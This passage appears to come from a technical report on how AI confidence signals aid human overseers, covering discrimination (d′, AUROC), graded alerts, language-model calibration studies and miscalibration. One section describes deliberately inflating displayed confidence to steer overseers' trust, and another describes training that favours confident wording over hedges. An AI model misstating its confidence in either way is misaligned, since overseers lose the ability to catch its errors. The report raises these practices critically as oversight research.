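How well a signal separates problems from harmless cases limits what grading can achieve, because dividing the signal into levels adds no evidence. If a system barely separates the two, problems will be hardly more common among its "Danger" cases than among its "Safe" ones, and even an overseer who responds perfectly to every level will gain almost nothing.

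### What the overseer sees at a given d′

When the two bell curves are equally wide, d′ determines AUROC. Take one problem case and one harmless case at random. The difference between their scores has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because each score varies by one standard deviation. The problem case scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, and the chance of that is:

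AUROC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ, the reverse of z, turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below that position. A d′ of 0.5 gives an AUROC of about 0.64, and a d′ of 1.7 gives about 0.89.

Suppose a system scores 100 cases, 30 of which have a problem, and sorts them by score into four groups of 25. The table shows the PPV of each group.

| d′ | AUROC | Highest scores | Second group | Third group | Lowest scores |
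|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 44% | 33% | 26% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 58% | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| 1.7 | 0.89 | 76% | 32% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 96% | 23% | 1% | 0% |

As d′ falls, all four PPVs move towards the base rate of 30%, and they reach it when d′ is 0. With a d′ of 0.5, more than half of the cases in the top group are harmless and nearly one in five in the bottom group has a problem, so an overseer can neither act on the top group nor ignore the bottom one. The display could use the same four colours in every row, so an overseer couldn't tell from the display when the colours meant little.

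### When extra levels are worth having

Zhou's baggage study included three aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, with d′ values of 1.05, 1.68 and 2.56. Zhou published how many bags would get each message, so we can calculate what an ideal overseer would gain from four levels instead of two. As before, an error counts as a loss of 1, a check always reveals the truth, and the overseer takes the action with the lowest expected loss for each message. The table gives the total loss per 100 bags.

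| Aid | Two levels, check costs 0.1 | Four levels, check costs 0.1 | Two levels, check costs 0.2 | Four levels, check costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right | 10.0 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| 80% right | 9.8 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 90% right | 6.4 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 7.2 |

If each check counts as a loss of 0.1, using four levels instead of two reduces the total loss by 0.3 with the weakest aid, 2.0 with the middle one and 1.1 with the best. With the weakest aid, 16% of the bags that the binary version labels "Safe" hold a forbidden item, so an ideal overseer would check all 100 bags, as if there were no aid. The four-level version labels 23 bags "Safe", and a smaller share of them hold a forbidden item. Passing these 23 bags unchecked avoids a loss of 2.3 from checks but adds a loss of 2 from missed items, so the overseer is hardly better off.

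With the 80% aid, the overseer passes the 62 bags that the binary version labels "Safe" and misses 6 items. The four-level version labels 20 of those bags, containing 4 of the 6 items, "Possible safe". Checking them costs 2 and prevents 4 errors. The 90% aid puts only 9 bags, containing 2 items, in this group, so checking them gains less.

When a check costs 0.2, the two weaker aids help the overseer no more with four levels than with two. Exactly 20% of their "Possible safe" bags hold an item, so checking those bags brings no net gain. But the 90% aid's top level has a PPV of 89%, high enough for the overseer to act on it without a check. This reduces the number of checks from 34 to 16 and adds one error, for a net saving of 2.6.

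Part of these savings comes from where Zhou's binary aid has its threshold. If it also gave an alert for the "Possible safe" bags, it would match the four-level aid exactly in all three rows where a check costs 0.1. In those rows the overseer only checks or passes bags, so two levels are enough. With the 90% aid and the more expensive check, the overseer acts on some bags, checks others and passes the rest, so even the best of the three possible binary thresholds gives a cost of 9.0, against 7.2 with four levels.

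Giving every alarm its best thresholds isolates the effect of discrimination. The next table shows how much the best three-level alarm saves per 100 cases compared with the best binary alarm, assuming bell curves of equal width and a base rate of 30%.

| d′ | AUROC | Check costs 0.1 | Check costs 0.2 | Check costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
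| 1.7 | 0.89 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 | 0.99 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A third level helps only if the overseer has enough near-certain problems to act on without checking, enough near-certain harmless cases to pass, and enough doubtful cases in between. A weak signal identifies hardly any near-certain problems, while a very strong one leaves hardly any doubtful cases.

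What counts as "near-certain" depends on the penalty for checking. If the penalty is 0.1, the overseer acts without checking only when the output is more than 90% likely to be right, and a signal needs a high d′ to put many cases above that threshold. If the penalty is 0.3, the threshold falls to 70%. The greatest benefit therefore shifts from very strong signals to moderately strong ones as the penalty rises.

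Better discrimination usually reduces the total cost more than extra signal levels do. When a check costs 0.2, an overseer with no signal checks everything, at a total cost of 20. The best binary alarm reduces this to 16.8 with a d′ of 1, to 13.1 with a d′ of 1.7 and to 9.4 with a d′ of 2.5. Raising d′ from 1 to 1.7 therefore saves 3.7, more than adding a third level saves anywhere in the table.

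### What people did with weaker and stronger aids

Zhou's experiment directly tested whether the benefit depends on the aid's quality. Eighteen graduate students had nine seconds to judge each X-ray image of baggage. Six used the 70% aid, six the 80% aid and six the 90% aid. Each student judged 100 images with the binary messages and 100 with the four-level ones.

With the weaker aids, the students' d′ did not differ reliably between the two formats. With the 90% aid, it was reliably higher with binary messages, averaging about 2.8 compared with 1.87 for four-level messages. The four-level average was well below the 2.56 that the aid achieved by itself. Zhou concludes that graded messages suit less reliable systems and that a very reliable system should give binary ones.

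The experiment gives little support to the first half of that advice. Zhou estimates that most of the students would have had a d′ of about 2 without help, although no one worked without an aid. By the formulas given earlier for combining evidence, a student at that level could gain only 0.14 to 0.25 from seeing all of the aid's evidence instead of a well-placed binary verdict. The published analysis implies that a difference between formats had to reach about 0.6 to count as reliable in a group of six. Even if grading had given the students with the weaker aids its full possible benefit, the experiment would probably have missed it.

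The loss with the 90% aid is large enough to take seriously but hard to explain. An ideal overseer could never do worse with four levels, and only 16 of every 100 bags got one of the two middle messages. If the students had guessed at random on those 16 bags and followed the aid on the rest, their d′ would still have been about 2.4, so they must also have overruled many of the clear "Danger" and "Safe" messages. Zhou suggests that the added messages caused stress and confusion. They may have, but three students who each lost about 2 points of d′ would account for the entire gap. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which is odd because the average result in one condition was also worse than the aid's.

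The students' opinions fit Zhou's advice better than their results do. Students with the 70% aid rated the four-level format highest for competence and perceived reliability, and said in interviews that they wanted more information even if it took longer. Those with the 90% aid were happy to follow its verdict. However, only one of the 15 comparisons of trust ratings was statistically reliable.

People also seem to use a smaller share of an aid's potential benefit as the aid gets more accurate. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021), people made yes-or-no judgments alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved their performance, but people came closest to making ideal use of the 60% aid and fell further short with the better ones.

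This happens because people give any aid too little weight, which does little harm when the aid is poor. Suppose a person has a d′ of 2 and the aids favour neither answer, so the 60%, 85% and 96% aids have d′ values of 0.5, 2.1 and 3.5. With ideal weighting, the person would reach 2.06 with the 60% aid, 2.9 with the 85% aid and 4.0 with the 96% aid. Someone who ignored the aid would miss a gain of 0.06 with the 60% aid and 2.0 with the 96% aid. A better signal therefore raises the limit on what an overseer can gain, but the actual gain may rise much less.

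The aid's discrimination also matters relative to the overseer's own. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared novices, whose average d′ was 1.32, with certified screeners, who averaged 2.31. It found that a diagnostic aid reliably improved the novices' detection but not the screeners', although the difference between the two effects fell just short of statistical reliability. A signal that is worth displaying to trainees could be of little use to experts.

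At the other extreme, an overseer may have little to add to a very good system. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. On average, they did not beat the system. About 74 of 160 people matched or exceeded its accuracy, and they had been more accurate without its help (86%, compared with 79% for the others). Some of those who scored exactly 95% had corrected both of the system's errors but overruled two of its correct answers.

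### How well language models' confidence works

An overseer can get a confidence signal from a language model in several ways. The model can state its confidence as a number. A developer can read the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, or to each option in a multiple-choice question. The developer can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Researchers usually report the AUROC of these signals. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a d′ of 0.7, 0.80 to 1.2, 0.90 to 1.8 and 0.95 to 2.3.

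Recent measurements of this separation cover almost the whole range from chance to near-perfect. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions that were easy for both. *The First Token Knows* (2026) used harder factual questions and small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured the model's confidence in the first word of its answer.

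For problems that need longer reasoning, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, averaged results from three open models, using one answer for stated confidence and eight for agreement. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to estimate whether an agent built on the same model would complete, or had completed, a hard programming task. The AUROCs were:

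| Task | Stated confidence | Word probability | Agreement between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy trivia | 0.94–0.96 | – | 0.77–0.79 |
| Harder factual questions, small models | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.66 | – | 0.90 |
| Law questions | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Hard programming tasks | 0.51–0.64 | – | – |

No type of signal is best everywhere. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well on easy trivia but poorly in law and competition mathematics. Agreement worked best in competition mathematics, probably because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so the wrong answers differ from one another. That result comes from only 60 problems, though. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that every signal, including agreement, was weak when GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, attempted problems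 from the same competition and solved hardly any of them.

Combining signals helps. Del and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement between just two answers and reached 0.80 on the science questions and 0.90 on competition mathematics, though the score on law questions remained at 0.65.

The choice of model matters as much as the type of task. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 33 models the same broad set of exam questions and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's average can also hide a field where its signal is useless. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied and professional questions and 0.49, no better than chance, on natural science.

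Models also differ in how often their most confident answers are wrong. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave medical exam questions to 13 models that return a probability for each option. Of the answers with a probability of at least 90%, between 1.7% and 12.8% were wrong, depending on the model.

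Technical details can make a good signal look poor. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested a very small model, mostly on questions about a given passage. The average probability of the words in the answer had an AUROC of 0.80. When the average also covered the formatting and a longer explanation, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC close to chance and took only 8 different values across 10,705 answers, so a display with a 0 to 100 scale would have given the overseer far fewer levels than the scale suggested.

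Training can improve these signals. Alves and Vermeersch trained a small add-on to predict errors from the model's internal state, and it reached 0.88. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training raised the AUROC of a probability-based signal from 0.84 to 0.88 on familiar kinds of question. For agents that operate apps, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports 0.72 for stated confidence and 0.86 for a score based on the agent's past experience.

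Most of the models in these studies are small or have since been overtaken, so the best current systems may do better. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed earlier measurements and found that most AUROCs for factual questions lay between 0.70 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. In the table of three-level alarms, that range corresponds to savings of about one error per 100 cases or less, unless checks are expensive. A well-placed binary flag would provide nearly all of the benefit.

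Yona and colleagues also calculated what this range means for a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has to reduce its errors to 5% by declining to answer. At an AUROC of 0.71, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. An overseer could check the withheld answers instead of losing them. The last column below, derived from their figures, shows how many of 100 answers the overseer would have to check for at most 5% of the rest to be wrong.

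| AUROC | Right answers withheld | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 62 |
| 0.85 | 28% | 43 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 25 |

Even with a perfect signal, the overseer would have to check 21 answers, so the signal at 0.95 is nearly as good as a perfect one. At 0.71, the overseer checks about three times as many answers as with a perfect signal.

### The same AUROC can be worth everything or nothing

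AUROC counts every error equally, but a warning is useful only for errors that the overseer would otherwise accept. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and that an unaided reviewer would notice 12 of the errors and miss 8. Two systems each flag 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. The reviewer checks every flagged answer, and checking always shows whether the answer is right.

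If one system flags the 12 errors that the reviewer would have noticed anyway, the reviewer does 20 checks and still misses 8 errors. If the other system flags the 8 that the reviewer would have missed, along with 4 of the others, the reviewer finds all 20. Developers who measure only AUROC cannot tell these systems apart. They would have to measure discrimination separately on the answers that reviewers get wrong.

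Overseers and AI systems may well miss the same errors, because when a fluent, plausible answer misleads a person, the system may also rate it as safe. This is the problem of correlated errors described earlier, where an overseer could add almost nothing at a correlation of 0.5.

AI systems can share errors with one another too. Before attempting the programming tasks, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted the same outcome, success or failure, in 87% of cases. Only 13% of these shared predictions were right, so an overseer who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have been badly misled. Having the agents look for bugs in the finished work before estimating revealed useful disagreement. They then agreed in only 44% of cases, and 38% of their shared predictions were right.

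Repeated answers from a single model have a similar weakness. In the trivia experiment, one model made nine errors, and in four of them all three additional answers supported the mistake. The other model had two such errors out of eight. An agreement score can't place these errors below any right answer, because they already have the highest possible score. At best they tie with the right answers, and a tie counts as half in AUROC. If s is the share of errors with full agreement, then:

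highest possible AUROC = 1 − s ÷ 2

The limits for the two models are 0.78 and 0.88, and the measured values were 0.77 and 0.79. Asking the first model the same question more times would help only if some of the additional answers disagreed with the earlier ones.

A high AUROC can also come from recognizing hard tasks instead of bad work. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to predict at each step of a game or online shopping task whether it would succeed. The AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 on recorded attempts. But a formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86 and did at least as well as the trained agent in two of the three environments. Long attempts tend to fail, and an overseer can see an attempt's length without a confidence score.

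Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had much more trouble distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. The first ability helps an overseer decide which tasks to give the agent, but an overseer who has to accept or reject finished work needs the second.

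### When failures become rare

As systems improve, errors become rarer, so each warning is less likely to mark a real error even if discrimination stays the same. Improvement can also reduce discrimination itself. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 answers and marks 14 of them as doubtful, along with 8 of its 80 right answers. Its AUROC is 0.80. A new version corrects 12 of the doubtful errors but only 2 of the 6 confident ones, and it marks none of the corrected answers as doubtful. It now makes 6 errors, marks only 2 of them as doubtful, and has an AUROC of about 0.62. The number of confident errors has fallen from 6 to 4, but their share of all errors has risen from 30% to 67%. In the earlier example, showing a score stopped reducing over-reliance at that share.

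A model's AUROC can rise without its confidence giving an overseer better warning of the mistakes it still makes. Cacioli compared successive models on the questions that the older one had answered wrongly with a confidence of 70 or more. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77, mainly because the newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly. It was hardly less confident when wrong, with an average confidence of 91 in its own mistakes. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80, and confidence in the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81, which does give an overseer better warning.

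Rare errors also make discrimination hard to measure. Cacioli's estimates for one model in one field were based on a median of 20 errors, and the typical 95% interval was 0.20 wide, so when the measured AUROC was 0.75, the true value could easily be 0.65 or 0.85. Halving that width would take about 80 errors, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of errors. To find 80 errors in a system that is wrong 1% of the time, someone would have to establish the right answer in about 8,000 cases.

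## What happens when the stated confidence is miscalibrated?

An overconfident signal can be worse than no signal, even if it ranks cases well. Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers at three confidence levels. Accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. Each check counts as a loss of 0.15 and always finds and corrects any error. An overseer should then check every answer with more than a 15% chance of being wrong.

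| Stated confidence | Answers | Share really right | Wrong answers | Action if the overseer believes the number | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40 | 95% | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| 90% | 40 | 70% | 12 | Accept | Check |
| 60% | 20 | 40% | 12 | Check | Check |

An overseer who believes the stated confidence accepts 80 answers, 14 of them wrong, and checks the other 20, for a total loss of 17. Without the signal, the overseer would check everything, because 26% of the answers are wrong, and the loss would be 15. The signal therefore increases the loss despite its AUROC of 0.78. If the stated confidence were accurate, the overseer would also check the answers marked 90%, and the loss would fall to 11.

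Underconfidence does less damage in this example. If the system labeled its best answers "80%", the overseer would check all 100 and be no worse off than without a signal.

### Repairing the numbers

An engineer can replace the labels with the true frequencies, which are 95%, 70% and 40% in the earlier example of mislabelled answers, and leave the ranking unchanged. The record of past answers used to estimate these frequencies doesn't have to be huge. With 100 past answers at a level that is right 70% of the time, the estimate will usually be within 9 percentage points of the truth.

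For scores on a continuous scale, the engineer fits a curve that maps stated confidence to observed frequency. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to do this for a neural network that forecast rain in Australia. Isotonic regression worked best. It fits a curve that never falls as stated confidence rises, so it may merge neighbouring scores but can't reverse their order. It cut the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points, while the share of correct forecasts stayed at about 80%.

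They also tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], by the same constant. It needs less data but is less flexible. In the example above, a constant that turns 90% into 70% would also turn 99% into 85%, which is too low for answers that are right 95% of the time.

### Do people notice?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 252 people which of three American cities a photo showed. People answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Half of the participants were also told whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and learned whether their answers to ten practice photos were right.

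| Average confidence | Warning and feedback | Noticed the miscalibration | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 17% | 30% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | – | 27% | 28% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 26% | 27% | 41% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 20% | 32% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | – | 27% | 29% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 20% | 32% | 8.0 |

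The switching rates seem to count all of the AI's answers, even those that matched the person's own, so they understate how often people switched when the AI disagreed with them. Even so, a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice, and most people didn't notice the gap.

Overconfident scores made people switch to wrong answers more often but didn't make them switch to right ones more often. Underconfident scores made people switch to right answers less often, with no matching drop in switches to wrong ones. This is puzzling because a simple change in trust should have moved both rates together. The three sets of scores may also have differed in how well they separated right advice from wrong.

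Warnings helped people notice the problem but not correct for it. People who knew that the AI was overconfident accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy hardly improved. This may be partly because the warning gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A warning that stated the size of the correction might have worked better.

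With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence. *Learning to Trust* reports an experiment in which 200 people used only an AI's stated confidence to judge whether each of 50 answers was right, and found out after each judgment whether it was. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Accuracy reached 88% with an underconfident AI and 86% with a well-calibrated one. Some people had an AI whose confidence was lower when it was right than when it was wrong, and 44% of them never properly learned to treat low confidence as a sign of a right answer.

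These conditions were unusually good for learning. The confidence scores had a d′ of 4, so a person who knew the right cutoff would have been correct 97% of the time, and every trial gave clear feedback. With the much weaker signals that language models usually provide, a person would need far more feedback to tell a miscalibrated score from bad luck, but many overseers never find out whether the outputs they accepted were right.

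Confident errors also affect people's trust and judgment after the stated confidence becomes reliable again. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answers were right. After ten normal answers, one group saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, followed by 45 normal ones. This group bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw only normal answers. Five right answers with very low confidence reduced bets less, but lowered people's earnings almost as much.

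In a follow-up, people who had seen five confident errors judged the last 20 answers almost as well as the others (90% correct, against 92%), but still bet less. An engineer who recalibrates a system already in use should therefore tell its users, because someone who has learned to read "90%" as 70% may otherwise apply the same discount to the corrected figure.

### What readers believe about an answer

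Many AI answers come without a confidence score, so readers judge their reliability from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from three models, now several generations old, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models computed internally but did not display. The internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated how often the models were right.

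Steyvers and colleagues had the models write long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words), or only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". The long explanations made people most confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Wording had a large effect too. People thought an answer was less likely to be correct when it began with "I am somewhat sure" than with "I am sure", and less likely still when it began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses to answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability. In these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked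 the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted, and they had no way to check it.

A model's stated confidence doesn't automatically follow its internal probability, so matching the two takes deliberate work. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the pattern behind their stated confidence. The paper's method reads the internal estimate and steers the stated number to match, which greatly reduced calibration error.

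### Calibrated but hard to use

Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that a person can use a score well. Suppose a doctor and an AI system assess 400 patients, 100 in each cell of this table, and the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above 50%.

| | AI shows 40% | AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks illness unlikely | 5 ill | 90 ill |
| Doctor thinks illness likely | 75 ill | 30 ill |

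The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it gives a 40% chance of illness are ill, as are 120 of the 200 it gives a 60% chance. The doctor's opinion is also slightly informative. But when the doctor and the AI both lean towards illness, only 30% of the patients are ill, perhaps because the same flaw in a scan misleads them both. The best policy is to treat only when the two disagree, which gives 330 right decisions out of 400, but no sensible doctor would do this. If the doctor is never less willing to treat when either opinion leans further towards illness, the best possible result is 290.

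*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that such cases exist for a broad class of decisions. It also proved that a stronger condition removes the problem, namely calibrating the score separately at each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the display would show 5% or 90% to a doctor who thinks illness unlikely, and 75% or 30% to one who thinks it likely. A doctor who treats everyone above 50% then makes all 330 right decisions. This requires the doctor to record an opinion before seeing the score, and the engineer to have enough past outcomes for every combination of score and opinion.

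The table is an extreme case, and the practical benefit may be much smaller. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile. They saw some of the pile and then a perfectly calibrated probability from an AI. The researchers controlled which cards people saw, so that people's impressions of the pile matched the AI's probabilities well or badly. People whose first guess was poor were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess when the match was good than when it was bad. But when the researchers kept the misleading cards and adjusted the AI's probabilities by multicalibration, the improvement was only about 2 points.

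### Confidence altered on purpose

If people give an AI's advice too little weight, a designer could exaggerate its confidence to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on questions about paintings, city photos, sarcasm and incomes. They first recorded how people changed their answers after seeing roughly calibrated advice, and trained a model to predict those changes. They then used the model to choose two constants, α and β, for altering the confidence shown:

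displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, advice that is no better than a coin toss is shown with 73% confidence. The AI's recommended answer never changes. In new experiments with about 50 people per task, the exaggerated confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. Among British participants, the improvement was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for city photos.

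This seems to contradict the finding by Li and colleagues that overconfidence reduces accuracy. The results may differ because the AI had a much larger advantage over people in the paintings study. Its advice was right 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time. If their errors were independent, the advice would be right about five times as often as the person when they disagreed, so almost anything that led people to follow it more would help. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%, so on the same assumption the advice would be right only 1.25 times as often as the person when they disagreed.

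Nizri and colleagues tried a milder alteration. Prospect theory holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. By the paper's formula, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, and 10% like about 17%. The researchers therefore displayed more extreme numbers, chosen to feel like the true ones. People's decisions about cancelling outdoor plans or approving loans then followed the forecasts more closely than with recalibrated numbers alone. Their decisions weren't necessarily better, because people can follow a forecast too closely.

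Vodrahalli and colleagues accept the objection that altered scores mislead the overseer, and say their method isn't suitable for practical use. An overseer is supposed to catch the system's errors, and exaggerated confidence hides the doubtful cases where those errors are most common. Li and colleagues add that a company with an interest in the outcome could use the same technique to push people into choices that harm them.

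The benefit of inflated confidence may not last, either. Participants in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues never learned which answers were right. People who get feedback learn to discount inflated scores, as in *Learning to Trust*, and a few confident errors can make them bet less on all of a system's answers. A plain recommendation with a well-placed cutoff, like the one that helped the loan specialists, is a more honest way to give the advice more weight, because it leaves out detail without stating a false probability.

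Scores could also be miscalibrated deliberately, to improve people's own calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show cancer, practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then worked alone. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts. Only the first group became better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.041 instead of 0.063. Accuracy improved about equally in all three groups. People's confidence tends to drift towards an AI's, and these novices started out far too confident, so a cautious example suited them. The experiment doesn't show that cautious scores help people who still have the AI's advice.

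### How calibration fails in use

Recalibration holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. The simplest change is in how often the system is right overall. If right answers still get the same scores as before, and wrong answers do too, then the odds at each level change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time (odds of 4) and then moves to harder material, where it is right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). The odds at every confidence level are multiplied by 0.375, so answers marked 90% are now right 77% of the time, and those marked 70% are right only 47% of the time. An engineer can correct all the levels after estimating just one number, the new overall accuracy, from a random sample of checked answers.

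The assumption behind this formula can fail on a new kind of task, because the system may make very different mistakes there. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which language models' self-assessment was informative on familiar material but deteriorated when the material changed. When that happens, the engineer has to measure each confidence level again, and may find that the ranking has got worse too.

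Training can also make calibration worse. Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes evidence that this favours confident wording, probably because confident answers seem more helpful to the raters. If a rater can't tell whether an answer is right, a hedge may make it look worse, so the model learns to leave hedges out. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the words models use to express confidence are an unreliable guide to the models' accuracy.

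### How well calibrated are current models?

Calibration varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words from books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. The benchmark uses the Brier score, on which lower is better and random guesses with a correctly stated confidence of 25% get 0.1875.

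| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident about spatial reasoning and exact words.

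The Brier score rewards accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but scored 0.143, worse than its actual 0.103. The ranking therefore doesn't show which model's "90%" an overseer can most safely take literally.

A strong model's stated confidence was much further off on research problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics. The model listed conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 in the final analysis, its average stated chance was 62%, but it settled 9 (10%).

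| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The ranking was still useful. The model settled 24% of the conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 7% of the others. The AUROC was 0.71, though this figure is rough because there were only 9 successes. A mathematician could use the scores to decide where to start, but not whether a conjecture was worth the effort.

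Recalibration would remove most of the error. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. Replacing its stated confidence with the observed rates (about 5% for stated confidence below 70%, 18% for the seventies and 33% for anything higher) would lower the score to about 0.08. That score is somewhat optimistic because the rates are tested on the same conjectures they were calculated from. Stating 10% for every conjecture would be enough to lower the score to about 0.09.

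Some of the overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the conjectures. Suppose a forecaster's estimates are too high as often as they are too low. A list of only the problems with high estimates will still contain more overestimates than underestimates, so the forecaster will look overconfident on that list. The same thing can happen when an overseer picks a system's most confident outputs from many candidates.

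## Should confidence be shown to overseers or used to choose what they review?

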